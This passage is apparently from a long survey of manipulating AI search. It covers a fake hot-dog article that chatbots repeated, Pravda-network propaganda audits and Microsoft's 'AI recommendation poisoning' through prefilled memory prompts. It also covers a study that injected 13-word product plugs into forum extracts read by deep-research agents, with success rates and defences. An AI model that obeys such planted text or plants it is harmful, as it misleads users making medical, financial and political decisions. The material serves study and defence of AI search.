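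The rewriter was told to preserve facts, but for some features it was also told to add quotations from experts. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them. A page that never wins is rewritten almost six times in 20 rounds, so if the errors are independent, about 18% of such pages would have material invented in at least one rewrite.

### What a search provider can change

A search provider can choose how sharply its ranker separates good pages from slightly better ones. In theory, a softer ranking can make publishers' behaviour more stable and keep useful topics covered. But some readers will see a weaker page first, and this immediate harm is easier to measure than the eventual benefit. A provider that judges each change by short-term clicks would therefore tend to reject a ranker that improves pages over time.

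The ranker may have less influence than the theory implies. In the LEMSS contests, changing the ranker affected the results less than changing the model that wrote the pages. But all the rankers in that comparison sorted pages strictly by estimated relevance, so the finding may not hold for randomised or diversified rankers.

Changing the ranker more often could reduce the advantage of trained agents. The best RLRF agent won 60% of rounds under the ranker used in its training, but only 27% to 29% under three others. An agent trained on a different ranker, Contriever, kept more of its advantage, winning 44% to 58% of rounds under rankers not used in its training. Changing the ranker is therefore an uncertain defence, and a publisher can retrain its agent with results from a few hundred queries. Frequent updates also make traffic less predictable for honest publishers, who may have changed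 nothing.

Simulations let researchers test ranking policies before anyone's income depends on them. Rankers are usually evaluated on fixed collections of pages, which Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) argue can't show how publishers will respond. Evidence from the live web is hard to get because search providers keep their query logs private, and hard to interpret because publishers change pages for many reasons besides rankings.

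The simulated contests, however, leave out much of what determines success in live search. Every page has already passed retrieval, links and reputation don't affect rank, and no publisher enters the market or goes bankrupt. The pages in the LEMSS and RLRF contests are only about 150 words long. Contestants also get a clear ranking after every round, while a publisher who checks a chatbot's answers sees citations change from day to day, partly by chance. This noise could slow the drift that CHASE found, or lead publishers to copy pages that were cited only by chance.

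In CHASE the ranker also stays the same for all 20 rounds, whereas a live provider can retrain its ranker when a feature stops indicating quality. To learn whether a new ranker leads to better pages, a provider could use it for a random half of topics for a year and compare what publishers write about each half. The usual test, which gives the new ranker to a random half of users, wouldn't work because publishers write the same page for both groups.

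## A false article that AI search repeated, and the rule that followed

In early February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. It ranked Germain first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" that never took place. It also listed a few real colleagues, with their permission, in lower places.

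Within about a day, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini chatbot and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the ranking when Germain asked about hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain had written the article himself, which Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says took about 20 minutes. A text generator would have saved most of that time, which matters much more when someone is producing a thousand pages than just one.

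Developers take months to train and release a model, so a day-old article could only have reached the answers through a search. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, nevertheless discussed the experiment as a case of corrupted training data.

### Why one page was enough

The topic was a data void, meaning that hardly any pages about it existed. Gizmodo notes that Google's data shows a flat line for search interest in it. The lack of other pages pushes two of the three factors in the formula for the chance of a citation close to one. A search was almost bound to retrieve Germain's page, and the model had nothing else to cite. A model also can't answer such a question from memory, so it is more likely to search.

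Germain reported only a handful of answers, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. A second invention, a ranking of hula-hooping traffic police, also appeared in chatbots' answers.

Nobody can now repeat the test with the original question, because news outlets have covered the subject. On February 25 an anonymous reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from xAI's Grok. The answer still called Germain the "reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion", but it also described the article as a deliberate fake and explained the experiment. A new test would need a different made-up claim, on a subject that nobody has written about.

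### Lists that companies write about themselves

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said the experiment began with a tip about manipulating AI answers. A common commercial version of this manipulation is the "best of" list, in which a company ranks the products in its own market and puts its own first. Models tend to select pages that directly address the shopper's question, as these lists do. For a narrow question, such as the best payroll software for dental practices, there may be few other pages to select from.

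Germain's BBC report also included more serious examples than the one about hot dogs. An AI Overview about a brand of cannabis gummies repeated the maker's false claim that they had no side effects. Google's AI results on hair transplant clinics in Turkey and on companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on paid press releases and sponsored articles. These examples show that the method can reach people who are making medical and financial decisions. They don't show how common the problem is, because an SEO consultant picked the searches to make a point.

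Competition should make it harder, but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Nestaas and colleagues got Bing to recommend invented cameras in competition with well-known brands, though mostly when the question named their own website. HouseFresh looked at something closer to normal use and found that manufacturers supplied many of the product facts in AI Overviews about air purifiers, but that finding doesn't show how many of those facts were wrong.

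A self-written list can also be right, since some company in every market makes the best product. To measure the harm, someone would have to collect the products that AI answers recommend because of such lists and test them against the alternatives.

### The Pravda network

Propagandists can fill voids on a much larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it in translation. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network mainly targets chatbots, not human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

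Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells its data, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. Daily Declaration (2025) reports that seven of the ten cited the network's articles. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew were on the network's sites, so the 33.5% is not an estimate for questions about Russia or Ukraine in general.

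Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They and NewsGuard use "LLM grooming" to mean planting false claims online so that language models will pick them up. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation.

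On April 22, 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They entered each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Another measure, links to the network's sites, depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers with a link to the network |
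|---|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five on obscure claims | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids: the search finds the network's articles when no reputable media have covered a claim. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, only four used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it undeserved credibility.

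Results varied widely between chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, in 27% of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Data voids can't fully explain those errors, at least not through visible citations. Gemini may have picked up the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed "yes". The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

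Data voids and deliberate planting are also compatible, since a void explains why a search finds a page and planting explains why somebody put it there. Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists could target voids, but doubt that this network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is not very convincing when publishing is so cheap, because a network that translates everything will fill some voids without having to find them first, just as a spam site can make its money from the few pages that attract visitors.

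### Later audits and how they chose their questions

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with 300 queries in five languages about the war in Ukraine, some neutral and some biased. According to the research summary *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, 18% of the answers included content attributed to the Russian state. The share was just over 10% for neutral queries and almost a quarter for queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views. A user who already leans towards the Kremlin's position may therefore see more Russian state content.

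In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of 3,000 answers from five models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the study examined claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that chatbots including Gemini had cited propaganda from a sanctioned outlet, such as a claim that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

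The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

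Those percentages include answers that named the Russian source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying the two rates shows that Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. These figures are fairer to compare with other audits. Mistral was also inconsistent when asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, with answers ranging from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. GDI says Russia had not taken it.

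| Audit | How it chose its questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | Answer repeats the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | Answer supports the claim | 5% |
| ISD | Neutral and biased questions about the war in Ukraine | Content attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
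| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Answer supports or amplifies the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answer repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the spread, though the models and dates differ too. An audit that uses only voids will produce higher rates than one that includes well-covered claims. None of these percentages is an estimate of what an ordinary user sees, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask about villages like Volnoye.

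In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) tested a case closer to ordinary use by asking about an election. Working for NATO's communications research centre in Riga, they collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary campaign. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian.

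The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those hostile citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the answers rarely mentioned the state connection. These citations were usually on well-documented topics, which weakens the data-void explanation. That explanation could still be partly right, because a topic can be well covered in Latvian and have few independent sources in Russian, but the assistants may simply favor sources in the language of the question. Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election had a similar problem, with a rate of 20.9%.

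Exposure did not rise as the Latvian election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mostly blame the way the assistants retrieve pages rather than a coordinated campaign. They also found the answers generally factual. But a citation of Russian state media can send readers to propaganda even when the sentence it supports is true.

False news about a current event creates a temporary void because reliable reports take time to appear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video that falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which the Council links to Russia. Lawfare describes a slower method, in which propagandists spread a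 story with distinctive terms across fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web pick it up.

Blocking known propaganda sites is of limited help. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, such sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers, compared with 30 without the list. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34). Blocking a site doesn't add a reliable report to the search results, and other pages may carry the same claim.

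### Planting a recommendation in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence the assistant directly, without competing in a search. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". It relies on the assistant's memory feature, which stores a user's preferences and applies them in later conversations. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the company has an advantage in that person's future answers, perhaps for months.

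Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. These businesses included health and financial services companies and a security vendor. Free tools let website owners add such a button without programming.

Microsoft's count covers attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its most alarming scenario, in which a finance director signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation, is invented. The practice is still worrying because it is hard to notice. A journalist can find a false article on a public page, but a planted memory affects one user, who may have long forgotten the click that planted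 it. Users can protect themselves by checking their assistant's stored memories and deleting any they don't recognise.

### Google's change of May 15, 2026

Three months after the hot-dog article, Google changed the opening of its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in the definition of spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes the company as saying it made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Search. Google's explanation does not mention Germain, and the timing alone can't show that the experiment prompted the change.

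Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* says Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into these AI answers. But PPC Land (2026) points out that the update added no new rules, and *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it was already enforcing the existing ones.

That position is plausible, because a page that Google removes from its index as spam also disappears from AI Overviews and AI Mode. The new wording matters mainly for a page that ranks without manipulation but is written to influence the AI's answer once it is retrieved. Before May, the publisher of such a page could argue that it had not manipulated any ranking. Most of the individual rules, including those on keyword stuffing and scaled content abuse, still refer to search rankings, so Google would have to rely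 on the general definition to act against such a page.

Google also published a guide to optimising for its AI features that month. The guide's main message, as WrittenlyHub's *Google Clarifies Which AEO and GEO Tactics Actually Matter* quotes it, is that this work is "still SEO". Google (2026) says the guide stresses "unique, non-commodity content" and corrects misconceptions about GEO. Practical Ecommerce lists several practices that Google calls unnecessary:

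- publishing an llms.txt file, a guide to a site's contents written for language models
- breaking text into short chunks for AI retrieval
- writing in a special "AI-friendly" style
- adding special machine-readable labels

Rewriting pages for AI search can work even if it is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues' AutoGEO considerably raised a page's share of Gemini's answers in the laboratory, although its rewrites often failed to get through Kim and colleagues' search engine. Google's advice fits the second result better. Its guide also warns against "inauthentic mentions", meaning manufactured references to a brand on other sites. Practical Ecommerce adds that AI systems can tell real mentions from fake ones, which seems inconsistent with the hot-dog championship case.

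Google's next spam update ran from June 24 to 26. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) quotes Google's description of it as "a normal spam update" and says it felt more widespread than usual. Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) describes it as slightly bigger than March's update, while the marketing agency Safari Digital found it far milder. These are impressions of ordinary rankings, and none measures a change in AI answers.

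The Talarico case shows that Google's AI tools could still repeat a planted falsehood in October, but not whether they did so less often than before. Someone could have measured the update's effect by asking the same few hundred questions before and after it, and counting how often the answers relied on self-promoting lists or known fakes. Each question would need to be asked many times because the answers vary so much from day to day.

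Other companies have mostly described their technical defences. Microsoft says Copilot filters known kinds of hidden instruction, separates a user's requests from outside content and lets users inspect its memory. Microsoft's Bing guidelines for site owners also forbid pages that try to plant instructions in Bing's language models, and such pages can be demoted or removed. In response to the Demos study, OpenAI said that ChatGPT cites its sources, filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, and Mistral said it took disinformation extremely seriously, according to InternetUA. Neither reply included rules on what publishers may do to appear in an answer.

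### What the rule forbids

Google's policies give clear answers for many GEO practices, and no clear answer for some of the most common.

| Practice | Relevant part of the policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a model in invisible text | Hidden text | Forbidden |
| Extra text shown only to a search engine's crawler | Cloaking | Forbidden |
| A near-identical page for every phrasing of a question | Doorway abuse, scaled content abuse | Forbidden |
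| Paid links from other sites | Link spam | Forbidden unless a tag marks them as paid |
| Bulk translation of other sites' articles with little added value | Scaled content abuse | Forbidden |
| Clearer titles and genuine statistics | None | Allowed |
| A company's list with its own product in first place | No specific rule | Unclear |
| A recommendation planted in another company's assistant | Outside Google Search | Not covered |

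Germain's article is hard to classify under the rules. It was a single page with visible text, and visitors saw the same thing as the crawler. The rule on scams covers false information about a business or service, but the article was about journalists eating hot dogs. Only the general definition fits, because Germain set out to deceive a search system. The rule on scams would apply more easily to a company that invented an award for its own product.

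On paper, the rule works quite well against the Pravda network, because Google can treat millions of translated articles as scaled content abuse without deciding whether any of them is true. The rule is of little use against the sources that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found most often. A Russian state news agency writes its own reports for its own readers, and it can mislead them without breaking any spam rules. A search provider needs a policy on reliability or state ownership to keep such sources out of answers or to label them.

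The rule is harder to apply when a site rewrites an honest page. Suppose a garden centre moves its main advice to the top of a page and adds a real survey, purely because a study found that models cite such pages more. It is trying to influence AI answers, and Google doesn't say when influence becomes manipulation. Google probably wouldn't object, because the changes also help readers. But if the garden centre added a true but useless statistic to every paragraph, Google's decision would depend on how charitably a reviewer read the page.

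Self-promoting lists raise this problem on a larger scale. A list on a company's own site that ranks the company first, with accurate facts and an obvious commercial interest, would pass Martinez's four tests and might well be useful to a reader who sees whose site it is. An AI answer can leave out that context and present the ranking as if it came from a neutral source. Google could fix this without classing the list as spam by stating in its answers that the company ranked itself first.

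## Text planted on forums that research agents read

A deep-research agent is an AI product that answers a question with a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one. Like other AI search products, the agent first splits the question into several searches. It then reads the results, writes further searches based on what it finds, and combines its notes into the report. STORM, a research system with public code, examines each topic from three perspectives and asks three rounds of questions from each perspective.

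Research agents seem to protect readers against any single bad page, because an agent may collect dozens of pages and one false claim among them should carry little weight. Germain's hot-dog article succeeded because the searches found nothing else. An agent also words its searches differently each time, so outsiders can't predict them.

But more searches give a bad page more chances to appear. Suppose a page turns up in 5% of searches on a topic. An AI answer based on one search has a 5% chance of including it among its sources, while an agent that runs ten independent searches has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The agent is safer only if the other pages outweigh the bad one when it writes the report.

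### The same few pages

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined how varied the agents' sources are. The Cornell Tech researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to five agents. The topics included antivirus software, cryptocurrencies, brunch in Detroit and how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service. Three of the agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) have public code, so the researchers could log every page that their searches returned. For the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, they could see only the citations.

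They counted pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-generated content, which is text that members of the public post.

| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 18.9% |
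| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | Unknown | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Unknown | Unknown | 0.4% |

More than half of the user-generated pages that each open system retrieved came from Reddit. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each open system retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their repeated ChatGPT runs, where many pages appeared only once but a small set appeared repeatedly.

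Some overlap is to be expected, because the researchers had a language model reword each starting question ten times. Those 11 questions were therefore versions of the same one, and a good search engine should return similar pages for all of them. The study shows that varied wording offers little protection, but it is weaker evidence about questions that differ in meaning. The researchers also chose topics on which people often consult forums and someone could gain from manipulation, so the shares in the table are not estimates for all questions.

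Outsiders would also find some of the pages hard to alter. Anyone can comment on a YouTube video, but only its owner can change the title and description, which supply much of the text these agents read. YouTube accounted for 32% of Gemini's user-generated citations and Reddit for 58%, or about 7% of all Gemini's citations.

### A simulated attack

Zhang and colleagues used software to intercept each open agent's search results and planted nothing on the live web. When a search returned a chosen page, the software added a recommendation for an invented product or business before passing the text to the agent. If no search returned the page, the agent received only ordinary results.

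In the main test, the agents received an extract from each page, typically about 25 words, and the software added about 13 more. Asked about Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM called an invented restaurant "highly recommended" and cited a real Reddit thread. Another test added about 130 words to the end of each full Reddit thread. The table shows how often a report named the invented target when a search had returned the altered text, with the share of all reports in brackets.

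| Text added to | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extract from one page | 51% (31%) | 49% (37%) | 38% (22%) |
| The extracts from three pages | 62% (41%) | 52% (46%) | 42% (33%) |
| Three full Reddit threads | 53% (19%) | 41% (31%) | 30% (18%) |

The paper's best-known result is that 13 words are enough to get a target into 38% to 51% of reports. That range covers only reports where a search returned the altered extract, a condition the abstract omits. Across all reports, the range is 22% to 37%.

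The tests with extracts probably exaggerate the danger. The added words made up about a third of the altered extract, and on the live web the search engine decides which words of a page to show, so a planted comment might never appear in an extract. The full-thread test avoids this problem. Its rates were only about ten points lower than those for three extracts, even though the planted text typically made up less than 4% of what the agent received.

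When a search returned the altered extract, the agents named an invented roadside assistance firm in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that language models are more sceptical of an unknown coin. These figures come from a small number of reports on each topic.

All three open agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to fool. The researchers didn't test the attack on the commercial agents because they couldn't intercept those agents' searches and considered it unethical to plant text where real people would find it. Gemini's 12.1% therefore shows that it relies on user-generated pages, but not that the attack would work on it. OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages in 748 citations, so it may be much less exposed, although an agent can use a page without citing it.

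### Three defences and what they missed

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM, which stops any attack through them. Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average score that a language model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale.

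The researchers say that this defence degrades the reports, but a loss of 0.04 points is weak evidence for that. They argue that the grader mostly rewards good writing, so scores would hardly change if first-hand accounts disappeared. This is plausible, but it means that they haven't measured the defence's main drawback. A fixed list of platforms also leaves gaps. Some of the study's reports cited Xfinity's customer forum, which was not on the list even though the public can post there.

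Another option is to screen text by its predictability before the agent uses it. The researchers tried three measures of predictability. As with the sales pitches added to product descriptions, the planted text was more predictable than honest text, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would discard the honest posts first. Removing predictable text instead doesn't help much, because even with the best measure, a random planted extract was more predictable than a random honest one only about two thirds of the time.

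A language model could instead judge each extract. This would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it judged only extracts from user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it judged all extracts. The researchers calculated these increases but did not test how many planted comments the model would catch. They expect it to remove some honest posts that name a product.

The last defence looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. The researchers compared each manipulated report with a clean one on the same question, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts. The averages were 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on different questions within a topic. An unusually low score therefore wouldn't reveal the manipulation. However, the comparison favours the attacker, because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway.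 A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question.

None of these checks tests whether the recommendation is true. An agent could look up the restaurant in a business directory before naming it, which would have exposed the invented restaurants in this study but not a real one that posts praise of itself under a false name. Requiring a second independent source would make such self-promotion harder, but it would also exclude a good new restaurant that only one honest customer has mentioned.

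### What happened on real forums

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community that discusses supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). The moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO", as 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports, and also blamed growing interest in peptides and a flood of AI use. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search results* (2026).

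Zhang and colleagues say several communities reported such attacks and changed their moderation after an early version of the paper became public. The r/biohackers moderators didn't mention the paper when they gave their reasons, so it may have had little to do with their decision.

One of the moderators described a suspected case to 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. It looked like an ordinary request for help until the poster added a link to the app, after other users had replied. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

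The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, mostly about compounds with little reliable evidence behind them. A search returned the altered extract for 99 questions, and Co-STORM named an invented compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the 460. The paper calls these recommendations, but in its published example Co-STORM wrote only that some users switched to the compound for better results. General questions about supplements, which were used in the main study, led to almost no recurring forum pages. Questions about obscure compounds are closer to a data void, where a forum thread may be the best source available.

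A 60-day experiment on Reddit also provides some evidence from live search. OtterlyAI, which sells measurements of AI visibility, built four Reddit communities to attract AI citations. In *Reddit GEO in 2026*, Tousseyn (2026) reports that their 240 posts had received 474 citations before Reddit removed all four for content manipulation. The count is the company's own, and the posts may have earned some citations on merit. OtterlyAI had published its method, so the case doesn't show how well Reddit catches people who hide theirs.

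### Reddit's response

Reddit has a commercial interest in stopping this spam, because OpenAI and Google's parent company pay for access to its forums. Its automated systems removed 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in early 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. Reddit says this cut users' exposure to spam by 20% in a year. Social Media Today reports that Reddit also removes almost two million fake votes a day and uses language models to find coordinated hype. Neither removal figure measures how much spam remains.

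Since March 2026, Reddit has also required some accounts to prove that a person runs them. TechSpot reports that the check applies only to accounts that behave like bots, for example by posting unusually fast. The check can stop bots, but not a marketer who types fake testimonials by hand.

Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can hardly forbid someone to praise a restaurant just because the comment might influence a language model, and the text alone often doesn't reveal who wrote it. The study did not measure how long planted comments survive moderation. Volunteers can miss even large frauds, as the paper notes. On Chinese Wikipedia, a single editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade.

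### Google's October 2026 guidance

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, reports that in October 2026 Google extended its advice on preventing user-generated spam to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Google advises the owners of these services to keep pages out of search by default if users make them only to share by link. Owners can do this by blocking crawlers or by adding a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines to leave a page out of the index. Southern (2026), in *Google Adds Indexing Advice For Shareable Pages To Spam Guide*, points out that, according to Google's documentation, a blocked page can still be indexed, so the tag is the safer choice.

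Google also tells owners to watch for sudden increases in new public pages and for a few users who create a large share of them. This should help against spammers who use a free website builder to publish thousands of pages, but it won't reveal a 13-word comment in an existing thread, because the comment adds no new page.

Older advice in the same guide, Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform*, is more relevant to forums. It suggests keeping posts by new users out of the index until those users have earned a reputation, and approving suspicious posts by hand. But a noindex tag applies to a whole page, so a forum can't use it to keep one comment out of search results without excluding the entire thread. Google says that preventing abuse is "usually not hard", but acknowledges that manual approval adds work.

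Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, takes the new guidance as a sign that Google will issue more manual actions. These would be poorly suited to dealing with planted comments. Google's spam policies have covered attempts to manipulate its AI answers since May, but a manual action penalises a site or part of it, so the penalty would fall on the forum and its honest members. The person who planted the comment has no rankings there to lose. Google could penalise the company that the comment promotes, but then a rival could plant comments praising that company to get it penalised.

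### Unpaid moderators and honest posters

Reddit took in $895 million in a single quarter of 2026, mostly from advertising, and Google reportedly pays it $60 million a year for its content, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The people who write and moderate the posts are unpaid. Novaknown estimates that 40 cents' worth of bought votes can lift a planted post to the level that chatbots tend to quote. The estimate leaves out the cost of an account and the votes that Reddit removes, but even several times 40 cents would be worth less than a few minutes of a moderator's time.

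Triedman told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to moderators and Wikipedia's editors. These volunteers agreed to keep a discussion useful for its members, and now they also check sources for products used by millions of people who never visit the forum. Zhang thinks it is mainly up to AI companies to solve the problem, since embarrassing answers hurt them. The companies also choose how much weight their models give a forum comment, and Zhang says the models treat a random comment almost the same as a government page.

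If AI companies stopped using forums, moderators would have less spam to remove, but honest posters would lose their influence on AI answers. Someone who has spent three hours trying to cancel an internet contract knows things that the provider's help page leaves out, and is unlikely to own a website that ranks well. The answers would rely more on company pages, and companies have reasons to slant what they publish. First-hand accounts may already be at a disadvantage. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reddit's AI search selected formal, highly upvoted comments more often and comments about personal experience less often.

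PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* notes that stricter identity checks deter real people as well as bots, and that communities whose members rely on pseudonyms have resisted them. Someone who wants to describe a drug's side effects may not post if it means proving who they are. Reddit says it wants to confirm only that a person exists, which is less intrusive but would not stop paid human posters.

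A gentler option is to label a recommendation in an AI answer as coming from one anonymous Reddit user. Google has added context labels to some Reddit material in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Labels keep honest accounts in the answer and let readers judge them, but they do little to discourage planted comments if readers follow the advice anyway. Moderators would still have to find the fakes, and when there are too many, they may close the topic, as r/biohackers did. That also stops honest members from starting threads about it and leaves AI companies with less of the conversation they are paying for.

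## Europe's dispute with Google over content hosted on established sites

Many newspapers and magazines let marketers publish pages on their sites. A coupon company, for example, may run a page of discount codes under a newspaper's web address and share the income with the newspaper. The page ranks higher there than it would on the coupon company's own site. The SEO trade calls this "parasite SEO", and Google's site reputation policy forbids it when the page is there mainly to benefit from the host's ranking.

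Publishers reply that they are selling space to commercial partners, as they always have. In November 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into the policy. Less than ten months later, Google stopped applying its penalties to searches in Europe.

### How a page borrows a site's ranking

Google generally assumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site. This is often the best guess available for a new page with few links and no history of reader engagement. The assumption also gives people a reason to pay for space on a good site.

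Google doesn't publish its ranking formula, but an example with invented numbers can show how a site's quality could affect a page's rank. In this example, a search engine scores each page by averaging the page's own quality and the quality of its site, both out of ten. An outside company puts a coupon page of quality 5 on a newspaper's site, which rates 9, so the page scores 7. A specialist coupon site and all its pages rate 6, so each page scores 6 and ranks below the newspaper's coupon page despite being better.

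An outside company can use a text generator to fill space on dozens of established sites for a few cents a page, so the only large expense is using the hosts' reputations.

The best-known case involving AI is probably *Sports Illustrated*. In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that the magazine had published product reviews by authors who did not exist, and whose portraits came from a website that sells AI-generated faces. An outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews. Futurism's anonymous sources said AI had written some of the text, while AdVon assured the publisher that people had written all of it. The publisher removed the reviews and ended the partnership. This happened before Google had a rule on hosted content, and nobody has shown that the reviews were there mainly to rank in search.

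### A rule that grew broader

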